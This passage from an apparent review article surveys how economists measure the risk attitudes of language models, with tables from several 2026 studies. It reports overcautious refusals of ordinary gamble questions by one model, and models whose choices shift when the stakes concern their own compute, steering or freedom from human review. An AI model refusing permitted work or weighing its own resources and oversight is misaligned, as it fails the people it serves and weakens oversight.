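If the formula is right, one purchase gives a more precise value of r than a whole price list. The agent with a certainty equivalent of 7.5 tokens should buy about $84 in red and $8 in blue. If it bought $50 and $25 instead, no single value of r would fit its choices in both tasks.

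Testing whether any utility function fits an agent's choices requires several rounds with different prices. Suppose the agent buys $20 in red and $40 in blue at the prices above. The prices then swap, so that red costs $2 and blue costs $1, and the agent buys $40 in red and $20 in blue. At the first round's prices, the second purchase would have cost only $80, so the agent could have afforded it with money left over, but it chose the first. At the second round's prices, the first purchase would also have cost only $80, but the agent chose the second. The agent has shown that it prefers each purchase to the other, and no utility function that increases with money can produce both choices.

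The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the reverse also holds. If a set of such choices contains no contradiction, either between two rounds or through a longer chain of rounds, some utility function fits them all. His work also supplies a measure of how inconsistent a set of choices is. The researcher reduces the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradictions disappear, and records the fraction of the budget that is left. In the example this is 0.80, because each rejected purchase cost 80% of the budget. A fully consistent agent scores 1.

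A score of 1 doesn't show whether the agent is cautious or bold, since every row of the table is compatible with it. It doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. An agent that always put all its money in the red account would score 1, even though after the swap it would be paying $100 for an even chance of $50 when the blue account offered an even chance of $100 at the same price. The test should therefore include a direct check that the agent never picks an option that is plainly worse than another.

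Wang and colleagues approached the question of fit from the other direction. They generated random pairs of lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or $200 against a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140, and recorded which one each model chose. They then tried many kinds of utility function, including the ones above and versions from prospect theory, which lets people treat losses differently from gains. For each kind, they estimated the settings that best explained the choices, using a rule that allows for some randomness:

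probability of choosing the riskier option = 1 / (1 + e^−b(U_risky − U_safe))

U is an option's expected utility, and b measures how reliably the chooser picks the option with the higher U. At b = 0 the chooser is equally likely to pick either option, and when b is large it picks the one with the higher U almost every time.

The researchers judged each function by how well it predicted choices they had not used to estimate it. The best function for each model predicted between 60% and 94% of these choices correctly. Wang and colleagues are right to insist on this check before anyone infers an attitude to risk from a fitted curve, but the lower figures are hard to interpret. A model whose choices are predicted with 60% accuracy might be following a rule that none of the functions describes, or it might be answering erratically. If the model chose the safer option in 60% of the pairs, predicting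 "safe" every time would be just as accurate. Asking each question many times, as Mikaelson and colleagues did, would distinguish an unfamiliar rule from erratic answers.

### Estimation from a model's internal scores

Researchers who study human subjects have to assume a rule for random choice, since they can't observe the process behind it. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the same rule is part of a language model's program.

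A language model writes one token at a time, a token here being a short piece of text and nothing to do with play money. Before each token, it computes a numerical score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule converts these scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(uᵢ/τ) / (sum of e^(uⱼ/τ) over all tokens j)

Raising the temperature setting, τ, makes a model's answers more random without changing which option has the higher score. Suppose the model must reply "A" or "B", and A's score is one point higher. It replies "A" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.

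Economists have used the same equation since the 1970s in random utility models, where a person adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a long upper tail, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the softmax rule. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the score of the answer "A" as the utility of option A, up to a change of scale. They read the scores directly from open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. The makers of closed models such as GPT-4o keep the scores hidden, so for the estimates Buchanan and Foster asked these models each question 20 times and inferred the score gaps from how often each answer appeared.

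Their questions offered two annual portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how far the return typically strays from its average. The prompt ended with the words "I choose Option", so that the next token had to be the choice. They assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

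The term in brackets is the variance plus the squared return, and β measures risk aversion. At β = 0, only the expected return counts. Consider one pair:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation | Variance plus squared return | Value at β = 0.004 | Value at β = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10% | 100 + 25 = 125 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| B | 10% | 30% | 900 + 100 = 1,000 | 6.00 | 3.00 |

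B's return is 5 points higher, and its bracketed term is 875 higher. The two portfolios are equally good when β = 5/875, or about 0.0057. Buchanan and Foster estimate β at 0.004 for GPT-4o mini and 0.007 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o mini should prefer B, the riskier portfolio, and GPT-4o should prefer the safer one.

How often each model acts on its preference depends on a scale factor, κ, which converts differences in value into differences in score. κ is estimated at 0.49 for GPT-4o mini and 0.38 for GPT-4o. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o mini should choose B about 68% of the time, and GPT-4o should choose A about 61% of the time. A customer who asked each model once would therefore quite often get an answer that goes against the model's estimated attitude.

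To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster run a regression, a calculation that finds the weights on return and risk that best explain the score gaps:

score gap = κ × (difference in return) − κβ × (difference in variance plus squared return)

β is the weight on risk divided by the weight on return, with the sign reversed. The pairs were chosen so that neither portfolio was plainly better, because a choice between a good portfolio and a bad one reveals little about an agent's attitude to risk.

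Many models also favour an option for its label or position, whatever it contains. Buchanan and Foster correct for this by asking every question again with the portfolios swapped. If "A" scores 1.4 points above "B" at first and 0.6 points below it after the swap, half the difference between the two gaps, (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1.0, is due to the portfolios. The remaining 0.4 is due to the label and cancels in the subtraction.

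Before relying on β, they run six checks on whether a model's choices behave like preferences at all:

| Check | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer "A" or "B" and nothing else |
| Reflexivity | Give both labels the same probability when the portfolios are identical |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with more return and less risk |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C |
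| Continuity | Pass through a point of indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the odds between two portfolios the same when a clearly worse third one joins the menu |

The transitivity check has to use separate questions, because the scores within a single question are numbers and so always form a consistent ranking. The models generally did well on the checks on return and risk, and badly on those on identical portfolios and irrelevant alternatives.

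The formula for V has a known defect. Because it subtracts the squared return, V eventually falls as the return rises. At β = 0.007, a certain return of 50% has a value of 32.5, while a certain return of 100% has a value of 30. Expected returns in the experiment were between 2% and 18%, well below the range where this happens, but the estimates would be unreliable for an asset such as a cryptocurrency that might double in price.

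One also cannot compare β directly with the coefficient r from a price list. If the portfolio is the investor's entire wealth and returns are near zero, r is about 200 times β, so r is 0.8 for GPT-4o mini and 1.4 for GPT-4o. Both values are well above the 0.29 of the agent in the token example, but that agent's coefficient refers to a single gamble, while these refer to the investor's entire wealth.

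The formula gives a break-even β of about 0.034 for the choice between a certain 5.5% and an even chance of 12% or 2%. The highest of Buchanan and Foster's twelve estimates is 0.011, so all twelve models should choose the risky fund, at least for a single year. This prediction could well be wrong, since Mikaelson and colleagues found several newer models unusually cautious in this same scenario.

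The method is also limited because it relies entirely on one token, which the model produces without first working through the problem. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that they are measuring a default preference. An agent that writes a page of analysis before it invests may choose differently, and its score for "A" will then depend on what it has written.

### Perceived risk and the response to it

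In lottery and portfolio tasks with stated numbers, the agent has nothing to estimate. In a real market, it must first judge how dangerous conditions are, so its trading record reflects both that judgement and its attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to measure the judgement and the agent's response to it separately. They gave six models and 100 people tasks about investing, how urgently patients need care, and steering a drone through wind.

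In each trial of the investment task, the model saw 60 past price changes for three assets of low, medium and high volatility. The simulated market switched between calm and turbulent periods without notice, and each asset's volatility roughly doubled in turbulent periods. The model had to describe each asset's trend, rate the overall market risk from 0 to 100 and divide its money among the three assets. Sun and colleagues then sorted all the portfolios into five groups, from the most cautious (1) to the most aggressive (5), by the share of money in the high-volatility asset.

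They link the rating to the portfolio with an ordered logistic regression, which is a logistic curve for outcomes with more than two ranked categories. If x is the model's risk rating divided by 100 and Y is the portfolio's category, then for each k from 1 to 4

ln [P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx

The four numbers θₖ determine how cautious the agent is at a given level of perceived risk. The slope β (unrelated to Buchanan and Foster's β) measures how sharply the agent responds to an increase in perceived risk. If β is negative, the agent becomes more cautious as it rates the risk higher.

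Sun and colleagues use the fitted equation to calculate the average category at every level of perceived risk from 0 to 100. Their measure of risk attitude is the average of these values. It runs from 1 to 5, and a lower number means more caution. For example, two invented agents might have the same slope, −6, but different θ values. The bolder agent's are −5, −4, −2 and −1, and the more cautious agent's are each 1.2 higher.

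| | Average category at a rating of 20 | At 50 | At 70 | Risk attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder agent | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| More cautious agent | 3.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Suppose the bolder agent rates a market at 70 and the more cautious agent rates the same market at 50. Both will choose portfolios that average 2.3, so a client who sees only the portfolios can't tell the agents apart. The difference matters if she wants them to choose differently. Better information about the market might bring the bolder agent's rating down to 50 and raise its average to 3.0. The same information wouldn't change the more cautious agent's choices, because it already rates the market at 50. That agent would need different instructions or further training.

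The absolute scores from the investment task are hard to interpret for two reasons. The published description of the market gives a single average growth rate, apparently for all three assets, so the volatile asset seems to have offered almost no reward for its extra risk. An aggressive portfolio may therefore be due as much to a mistaken belief that riskier assets must earn higher returns as to a willingness to take risk. The boundaries between the five categories also depend on the pooled portfolios of everyone in the study, so adding a model that took much more risk could shift them and change every score.

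Separating a model's attitude to risk from its perception of risk depends on taking its ratings at face value. If two models react identically to the same prices, but one habitually rates the risk at 70 where the other rates it at 50, the first will look bolder because it invests the same amount at a higher rating. In the investment task, each model also gives its rating and portfolio in the same reply, so it could pick a rating that suits the portfolio it is about to propose. Researchers can compare different models' ratings of identical price histories, but a gap could come from either a different view of the danger or a different use of the scale.

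## What attitudes to risk do current models show?

Mikaelson and colleagues tested nine current language models from eight developers in November 2026. Most chose almost as a risk-neutral person would on small, abstract gambles, but several of the same models became cautious when the question was about a pension fund.

The table shows the sure amount that each model valued the same as a coin toss. In the token game, each model chose for itself. The dollar gambles came with no story, and their sure amounts are calculated from the study's normalised scores.

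| Model | 20 tokens or nothing | $8 or nothing | $400 or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | $3.80 | $190 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | $3.80 | $190 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.64 | $3.70 | $185 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 9.50 | $3.77 | $172 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | $3.62 | $165 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | $3.22 | $137 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | $3.40 | $123 |
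| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | $2.75 | $65 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 9.50 | none | none |

Because the sure amounts rise in steps, a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 tokens, $3.80 and $190. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are therefore risk-neutral in all three columns. Qwen3-8B has no dollar values because it took even the lowest sure amount, which the researchers count as a failure to do the task.

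GLM-5.2's attitude to risk varies between tests, so a single number can reveal little about it. The model is neutral in the token game but values an even chance of $400 at $65. The larger stake explains part of this difference, since GLM-5.2 grows more cautious as the sums rise, but even on the $8 toss it gives up almost a third of the expected value. The currency isn't the cause, because GLM-5.2 chose in the same way when the researchers put the larger bare gambles in tokens. The most likely remaining cause is the text around the gamble.

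Llama 4 Maverick's written reasoning supports this explanation. On the bare dollar gambles, the model wrote that the question didn't give the decision maker's attitude to risk, so it assumed one, and its assumption changed with the stake. When the question named a decision maker and a purpose, the model's choices were almost always close to risk-neutral.

Mikaelson and colleagues also averaged each model's choices over 21 conditions, covering eight versions of the token game and 13 realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. On this average, Claude Opus 5 was much more risk-averse than the other leading models. Its caution came from the scenarios. In nine of them, it was more cautious than in a bare gamble of the same size.

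The largest shift came when the choice was about independence rather than money. Opus 5 was asked to choose how many of its decisions it could make without human review. In one reply, it accepted a guaranteed 14 in 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, explaining that it did not value independence for its own sake. That reply is poor evidence of risk aversion, since someone who doesn't want a prize has no reason to gamble for it.

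### The trend towards neutrality

Among OpenAI's models, the older ones were more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble to 15 OpenAI models from five generations. The full-size model's certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The smaller versions moved toward risk neutrality less steadily. GPT-4.1 mini scored 10.02, while the much later GPT-5.4 nano scored only 7.06. But by GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

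The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families to see whether other developers' models had changed in the same way. In six families, the newer model chose the option with the lower expected value less often. The exception was GLM, whose newer model was the most cautious of the panel on bare gambles. Two models per family are too few to establish a trend for any one developer, but six changes in the same direction are unlikely to be a coincidence.

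### Stability when the question changes

Newer models also give steadier answers. For four leading models, the researchers measured how much the certainty equivalent of the 20-token gamble moved when they repeated or altered the question. The spreads are in tokens, and a larger spread means a less stable model.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
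| Nothing (repeated question) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| An added sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Order of the two options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choices shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the answer | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

Mikaelson and colleagues' figures show that Opus 5 is clearly the least stable of the four models, although they write at one point that it is "substantially more stable" than the others. The rows for wording and added sentences leave out the most divergent fifth of the versions, so the full spread for Opus 5 could be larger.

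In the token game, Opus 5 was only about 0.4 tokens more cautious than a risk-neutral model. Swapping the order of the two options shifted its choices by more than that, 0.95 tokens. The researchers averaged over both orders, which is the right way to compare models, but a customer who asks once will get an answer based on only one order.

The zeros for the other models don't rule out small changes, because the sure amount rose in steps of a whole token. A model that always switches between 9 and 10 tokens will show no change until a rewording moves its switching point by a full step. Even so, these models gave nearly the same answers to dozens of versions of the question, which older models did not do.

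### Do newer models simply follow expected value?

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the two trends have the same cause. They hypothesize that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value of the gamble and choose the larger number. A calculation gives the same result however the question is worded, so these models would look steady without having a steady attitude to risk.

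The earlier GPT models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together and when they could write out their reasoning before answering. Both conditions make it easier to calculate an expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

In scenarios where models were cautious, rewording changed their answers less when a bad outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the seizure of a bank. In these scenarios, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1% to 6% of the range between the worst and best payoffs, compared with 15% to 24% when a bad outcome just meant less of something, such as revenue. The models were about equally far from expected value in both kinds of scenario, so following expected value can't be the only source of stability. It seems that any clear rule can make a model stable, including a rule never to risk disaster.

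The most direct evidence is the models' written reasoning. The researchers collected all 13,538 answers in which a model picked the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those in which it picked the higher. Two other language models classified the answers without being told which model had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

The older models could calculate expected value. Most models, old and new, stated an expected value in at least 93% of their answers that went against it, and outside the GLM family, miscalculation explained at most 5% of any model's departures. The older models mostly departed from expected value because of the scenario. For example, GPT-4o might calculate that the gamble had the higher expected value, then decline it because of who would suffer if it failed.

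Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from older to newer models in all seven model families. In the GPT family, it rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

This is good support for the hypothesis, with two reservations. A model's written explanation may not describe what produced its choice, as Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge. The classifying models also gave conflicting answers on whether a reply that mentioned the scenario had deliberately disregarded it. The distinction would matter to the saver who needs $15,000 for her flat, because an agent that decides the risk is worth taking has done its job only if it has considered her need.

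### More caution with larger sums

If newer models always followed expected value, the size of the stake wouldn't affect their choices. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. The table shows the risk premium as a share of expected value.

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
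| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

At the largest stakes, Sonnet 5 would accept a sure $7.6 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The coefficient of relative risk aversion that fits its choices rises from about 0.75 at $10 to about 1.9 at $10 million, so the usual formula with a single coefficient can't describe them.

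The question stated the expected value, so a failure to calculate it can't explain the models' caution. The four leading models were shown which option paid more on average and still gave up part of the difference. Stating the expected value may also have influenced the other two models. Llama 4 Maverick was close to risk-neutral at every stake here, although it became more cautious on the bare dollar gambles as the stakes rose from $4 to $200.

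Mikaelson and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the effect. The models may have learned it from text about people, who also become more cautious when more is at stake. Or alignment training, which teaches models to be helpful and avoid harm, may also make them more careful about decisions with large consequences. For the second reason, they cite *AI as Decision-Maker* by Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025).

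The better way to test whether alignment training changes a model's attitude to risk is to compare the same model before and after that training, at both small and large stakes. Comparing finished models from different companies can't answer this, because they differ in many other ways.

A customer might let Sonnet 5 invest $1,000 for a few months, like what it does, and then hand over her retirement savings and find that it is much more cautious with the larger sum. She might well approve, but she would not have learned of the change from the trial.

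### The pension fund

GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 were strongly risk-averse in the scenario about the schoolteachers' pension fund. By the researchers' definition, this means they would accept a sure return below 5.6% a year instead of a gamble between 12% and 2%, which averages 7%. For GPT-5.6, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, this scenario was the only one of the 21 conditions in which the context clearly changed their behaviour.

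The models gave sensible reasons. Opus 5 argued that a pension fund owes fixed amounts, so a shortfall hurts its members more than a surplus helps them. GPT-5.6 took a guaranteed 5.5% because ten years at 2% would endanger the teachers' retirement. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the training data contain so much specific advice about prudent investing that the models can easily draw on it.

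Some models also did more elaborate calculations than usual, such as compounding the returns over ten years. The researchers found 82 such answers across all the scenarios, 74 of them about the pension fund. The models weren't always more cautious when they calculated more, since 53 of the 82 answers still chose the option with the higher expected value.

However, the choices were not very stable. Several models that had been consistent elsewhere failed a basic check here, as they were sometimes less likely to accept a sure return when it was higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash took a sure 5% in one reply and refused the same 5% in another, on the grounds that most pension funds need between 6.5% and 7.5% to meet their obligations.

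Opus 5 also gave opposite answers when offered a sure 5%, and in its case the calculations show why. In one reply, it applied a risk-aversion coefficient of about 5 to the fund's wealth after ten years and correctly concluded that the sure return was better. In the other, it claimed that even with a coefficient of 10 the gamble was worth as much as a sure 5.9% a year, so it took the gamble.

The 5.9% figure would be right for a one-year gamble, but here one coin toss decides the return for the whole decade, so the two outcomes are much further apart. With a coefficient of 10, the gamble is worth only about 2.8% a year, and any coefficient of 3 or more makes the sure 5% the better choice. Opus 5's "risk-neutral" choice came from a mistake about compounding, and a researcher who recorded only its final answers would have attributed the difference to an unstable attitude to risk.

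The models may have been careful because of the word "pension", the legal duties of a fund manager, the mention of teachers, or investing in general, and one scenario isn't enough to tell which. Researchers could test this by keeping the returns the same and changing the client to a wealthy private investor. Until someone does, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is risk-neutral with tokens will also be risk-neutral with savings.

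### Refusals by Claude Opus 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues also tried to test Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, but left it out of the comparison because it refused to answer so many questions. In the plain token game, it refused every time it was asked to choose for itself and 69% of the time it was asked to choose for a human. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of the questions about AI systems and 33% of those about human affairs. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 had answered all of almost 36,000 similar questions.

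The wording seems to have triggered many of these refusals. In the scenario about an AI system's autonomy, the refusal rate was 89% when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Even a dollar gamble with no story produced refusals in up to a third of cases. The safety filter that blocked the answers returned no reason, so the researchers couldn't investigate further.

Opus 5.5's refusals to choose are not evidence of the "more extreme risk aversion" attributed to it. A risk-averse chooser would take the sure amount, but Opus 5.5 took neither option, so its preference is unknown. In practice, an agent that is too cautious earns its client a lower return, while an agent that refuses leaves the money where it is, even if that is a single risky share.

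### Twelve risk-averse models

Buchanan and Foster seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about levels of risk aversion. All twelve models in their study were risk-averse. Their estimates of β, the weight on risk, ranged from 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Mistral's small model Ministral 3. Such a difference can lead two models to choose different portfolios, as the examples with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed.

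The models passed the checks on the content of their choices. Every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Their rankings also contained almost no cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), although Claude 4.5 Haiku scored only 0.86 out of 1 on this check.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed something that should have made no difference. When offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o picked the one with the same label more than 99% of the time. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs the client nothing, since the portfolio is the same either way.

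Position also affected choices between different portfolios, however. For the seven models whose internal scores were available, the researchers counted how often a model picked the same position after they had swapped the options:

| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Portfolios of about equal value to the model | 42% |

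The middle row should concern a client most, because nearly all real investment decisions trade return against risk. In about one in seven of the choices in that row, the position of the options on the page determined which one was chosen.

Adding an irrelevant third option had an even stronger effect. GPT-4o scored 0.30 on this check, which means that adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the original two by a factor of about 5.6. A shift of that size could turn a three-to-one preference for one fund into an almost two-to-one preference for the other. Google's Gemma 4 performed worst, with a score of 0.12, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

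A seller of financial products could exploit this weakness without lying, just by listing an unattractive fund beside the one it wanted the agent to buy. Buchanan and Foster did not test such a case, and the added fund might not always make the agent more likely to choose the one the seller wants, but the effect is large enough to make this worth testing.

Rewording the question changed some of the estimates of β considerably:

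| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Neutral synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

The numbers in brackets are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Ministral 3 was the most risk-averse of the twelve models, but only with the original wording. The small Llama model went from strongly risk-averse to almost risk-neutral when it was given the same facts in a compact list.

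The change in the small Llama model is smaller in practice than it looks. Take the earlier choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation and one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. The estimates imply that the model picks the safer portfolio about 53% of the time with the original wording and about 48% of the time with the compact list. Both rates are close to 50%, so knowing whether the model is labelled "risk-averse" or "risk-neutral" helps very little in predicting what it will choose.

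### Why the two studies disagree

The models in the two studies differ in age, which probably explains part of the disagreement. GPT-4o was risk-averse in both studies, and was the most cautious of the older models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B, which was neutral in their token game, had one of the lowest estimates of β. However, Buchanan and Foster found that Gemma 4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which are much newer than GPT-4o, were also risk-averse, though less so.

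Another difference is that Buchanan and Foster made their models answer with a single token, before they could reason. The early GPT models were indeed more cautious when they had to answer directly. But when Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning first, the effect on risk aversion was mixed:

| Model | β, direct answer | β, after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.005 |
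| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.004 |

Reasoning made all four models more decisive but did not make them neutral. It also strengthened each model's bias towards one position. These are small models, and a leading model may well use its reasoning better.

A portfolio question also requires less reasoning than a coin toss, where the model has to calculate the expected value. The portfolio task states the expected return of each option, so a model could maximise it just by picking the larger number. The twelve models still gave weight to the standard deviation.

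The framing of the question therefore looks like the most important difference. Buchanan and Foster asked about an "annual financial portfolio", and the newest models also became cautious when Mikaelson and colleagues asked about an investment. On investment questions, the newest models may even be more cautious than the twelve older ones, since the older models' β estimates suggest they would choose the risky pension fund, while GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often took the sure return. This comparison is only suggestive because the two tasks differ in length and in who bears the loss.

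A direct test would cost little. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 the same portfolio questions, with and without written reasoning, and then present the same payoffs as a game for tokens. Neither study compared these two framings on the same set of models. Until someone does, it would be wrong to describe current models as simply risk-neutral or risk-averse.

### The same attitude in different domains

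If the frame matters so much, a test in one domain may not reveal much about another. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic that results carry over. Among their six models, mostly from late 2025, those that were more cautious about investing were usually also more cautious in decisions about patients and drones.

Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most conservative with patients and investments. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the tasks (a Kendall's W of 1), but only after excluding Grok 4.

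With Grok 4 included, the agreement score from the published rankings is about 0.62. Agreement that strong would arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so six models are too few to establish a general rule. More encouragingly, the rankings on the investment and medical tasks agreed perfectly even with Grok 4 included.

Models can also keep the same ranking across domains while the amount of risk they take changes a lot. For example, every model might choose a safer portfolio when the subject is a pension. A customer could then use a test in one domain to find a model that is relatively cautious in another, but not to predict how much of her money it would put into shares.

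Sun and colleagues also checked whether each model responded in the same way to repeated trials. The results for the investment task were as follows:

| Model | Variation in its rating of the same market | Most common choice at a similar rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.0% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8.9% | 70% |
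| Grok 4 | 12.0% | 97% |

The middle column is the standard deviation of the model's risk ratings as a share of their average. The last column shows how often the model chose its usual type of portfolio when its rating was about the same. Grok 4's ratings varied the most, but it chose very consistently for a given rating. Gemini 3 Pro departed from its usual choice in almost a third of cases. Grok 4 might therefore change a client's portfolio because its risk rating had changed, while Gemini 3 Pro might do so even when its rating was about the same.

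These models were much less steady than the newest ones were in the token game, probably partly because they are older. The task is also harder to reduce to a formula, because the models weren't told the odds and had to estimate them from past prices.

The 100 people in the study varied more in their attitudes to risk than the six models did. Six models would tend to cover a narrower range than 100 people even if their attitudes came from the same distribution, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, some clients will be bolder or more cautious than any model they could choose, and switching to another company's agent will not be enough to find a match.

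## Are experiments made for people valid for machines?

Economists designed lottery choices and portfolio tasks for people, and the results could be misleading when the subject is a language model. A model can't spend its winnings, its training data probably includes descriptions of the experiment, and researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. The experiments can still be useful, but several of these differences change what a result means.

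### Payment

The economist Vernon Smith explained in 1976 and 1982 how experimenters can use payment to control what subjects want, an idea economists call induced value. Suppose an experimenter promises a buyer in a laboratory market $8 for every plastic chip she brings back. The chip is otherwise worthless, but the buyer should now be willing to pay up to $8 for one, and the experimenter knows this without asking about her tastes.

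Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, list three of Smith's conditions for such payments. A language model meets at most half of one:

| Condition | What it requires | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The subject prefers more of the reward to less | The model has no known use for money |
| Salience | The reward depends on the subject's choices, and she understands how | The instructions can state the link, but the model receives nothing |
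| Dominance | The reward outweighs other influences, such as boredom or a wish to please the experimenter | No reward competes with habits from training |

In tests of risk attitude, payment instead gives people a reason to truthfully reveal the attitude they already have. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that a model is less likely than a person to misreport its preferences, so they conjecture that leaving out the payment changes little. They gave four models from 2024 and early 2025 the budget-line task, with and without a hypothetical payment rule, and the consistency of the choices barely changed. However, an agent can be perfectly consistent at any level of caution, so this result doesn't show that promising payment leaves a model's risk attitude unchanged.

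Mikaelson and colleagues tested the attitude itself. They kept the gamble between 20 tokens and nothing, but explained what the final number of tokens would determine. In one version, more tokens gave the recipient, either the model or another AI system, more processor cores to help with future tasks. In another, more tokens meant developers would steer the recipient's later answers more strongly towards helpful behaviour. When the recipient was a person, each token was worth $10.

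| Model | Consequences that made it more cautious |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Cores and steering, for itself and for another AI |
| Kimi K3 | Cores and steering for itself, steering for another AI |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Cores and steering for another AI, money for a person |
| GLM-5.2 | Cores and steering for another AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Steering, for itself and for another AI |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Steering for itself |
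| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Money for a person |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Qwen3-8B | No usable result for cores or steering |

The researchers count eight of the nine models as reacting but identify valid reactions for only seven. Qwen3-8B's answers moved the most, by up to four tokens, but failed the basic check that a model should accept a sure amount more often as that amount rises. In 18 of the 20 comparisons that showed a reliable change, the answers moved towards the sure amount.

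People also become more cautious when the stakes are real, but Mikaelson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models believed in the consequences. The extra text alone may have changed some answers. Adding a sentence with no consequence attached could move Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 0.9 tokens, so we can learn little from a smaller shift. The result for Gemini 3.8 Flash is more convincing, because such sentences hardly affected its certainty equivalent, while money for a person moved it by 0.67 tokens.

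The consequence may also have changed the model's estimate of how useful the tokens were. The instructions gave no exchange rate between tokens and cores, so a model could reasonably assume that the first few extra cores help most. It would then prefer the sure amount even if it treated the exercise as fictional.

The researchers also report that the effects of the recipient and of money add up without influencing each other, but their design can't show this. They compare a model's own tokens with a person's tokens, and then a person's tokens with a person's money. These two differences always add up to the total difference between the model's tokens and the person's money, whether or not the effects influence each other. Testing the claim would need a fourth condition in which the model receives money.

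Promising a model something it will never get raises another problem. Experimental economists forbid deception because subjects who have been fooled stop believing the instructions. The broken promise might reach a later model through the published study. But at least when the promised recipient is a person, the experimenter could keep the promise by picking one of the model's choices at random and paying somebody the result.

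The best reply to the whole objection is that an agent acting for someone else doesn't need a payoff of its own. A trustee can invest well for a child without wanting the child's money. If an agent follows instructions, telling it that "each chip is worth $8 to your client" can give it a reason to value the chips, as payment does for a human buyer. This reply is strong for experiments that state what the client wants, but weaker for the tests of default attitudes in the last two sections, where nobody told the model what the money was for.

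### Familiarity with the experiments

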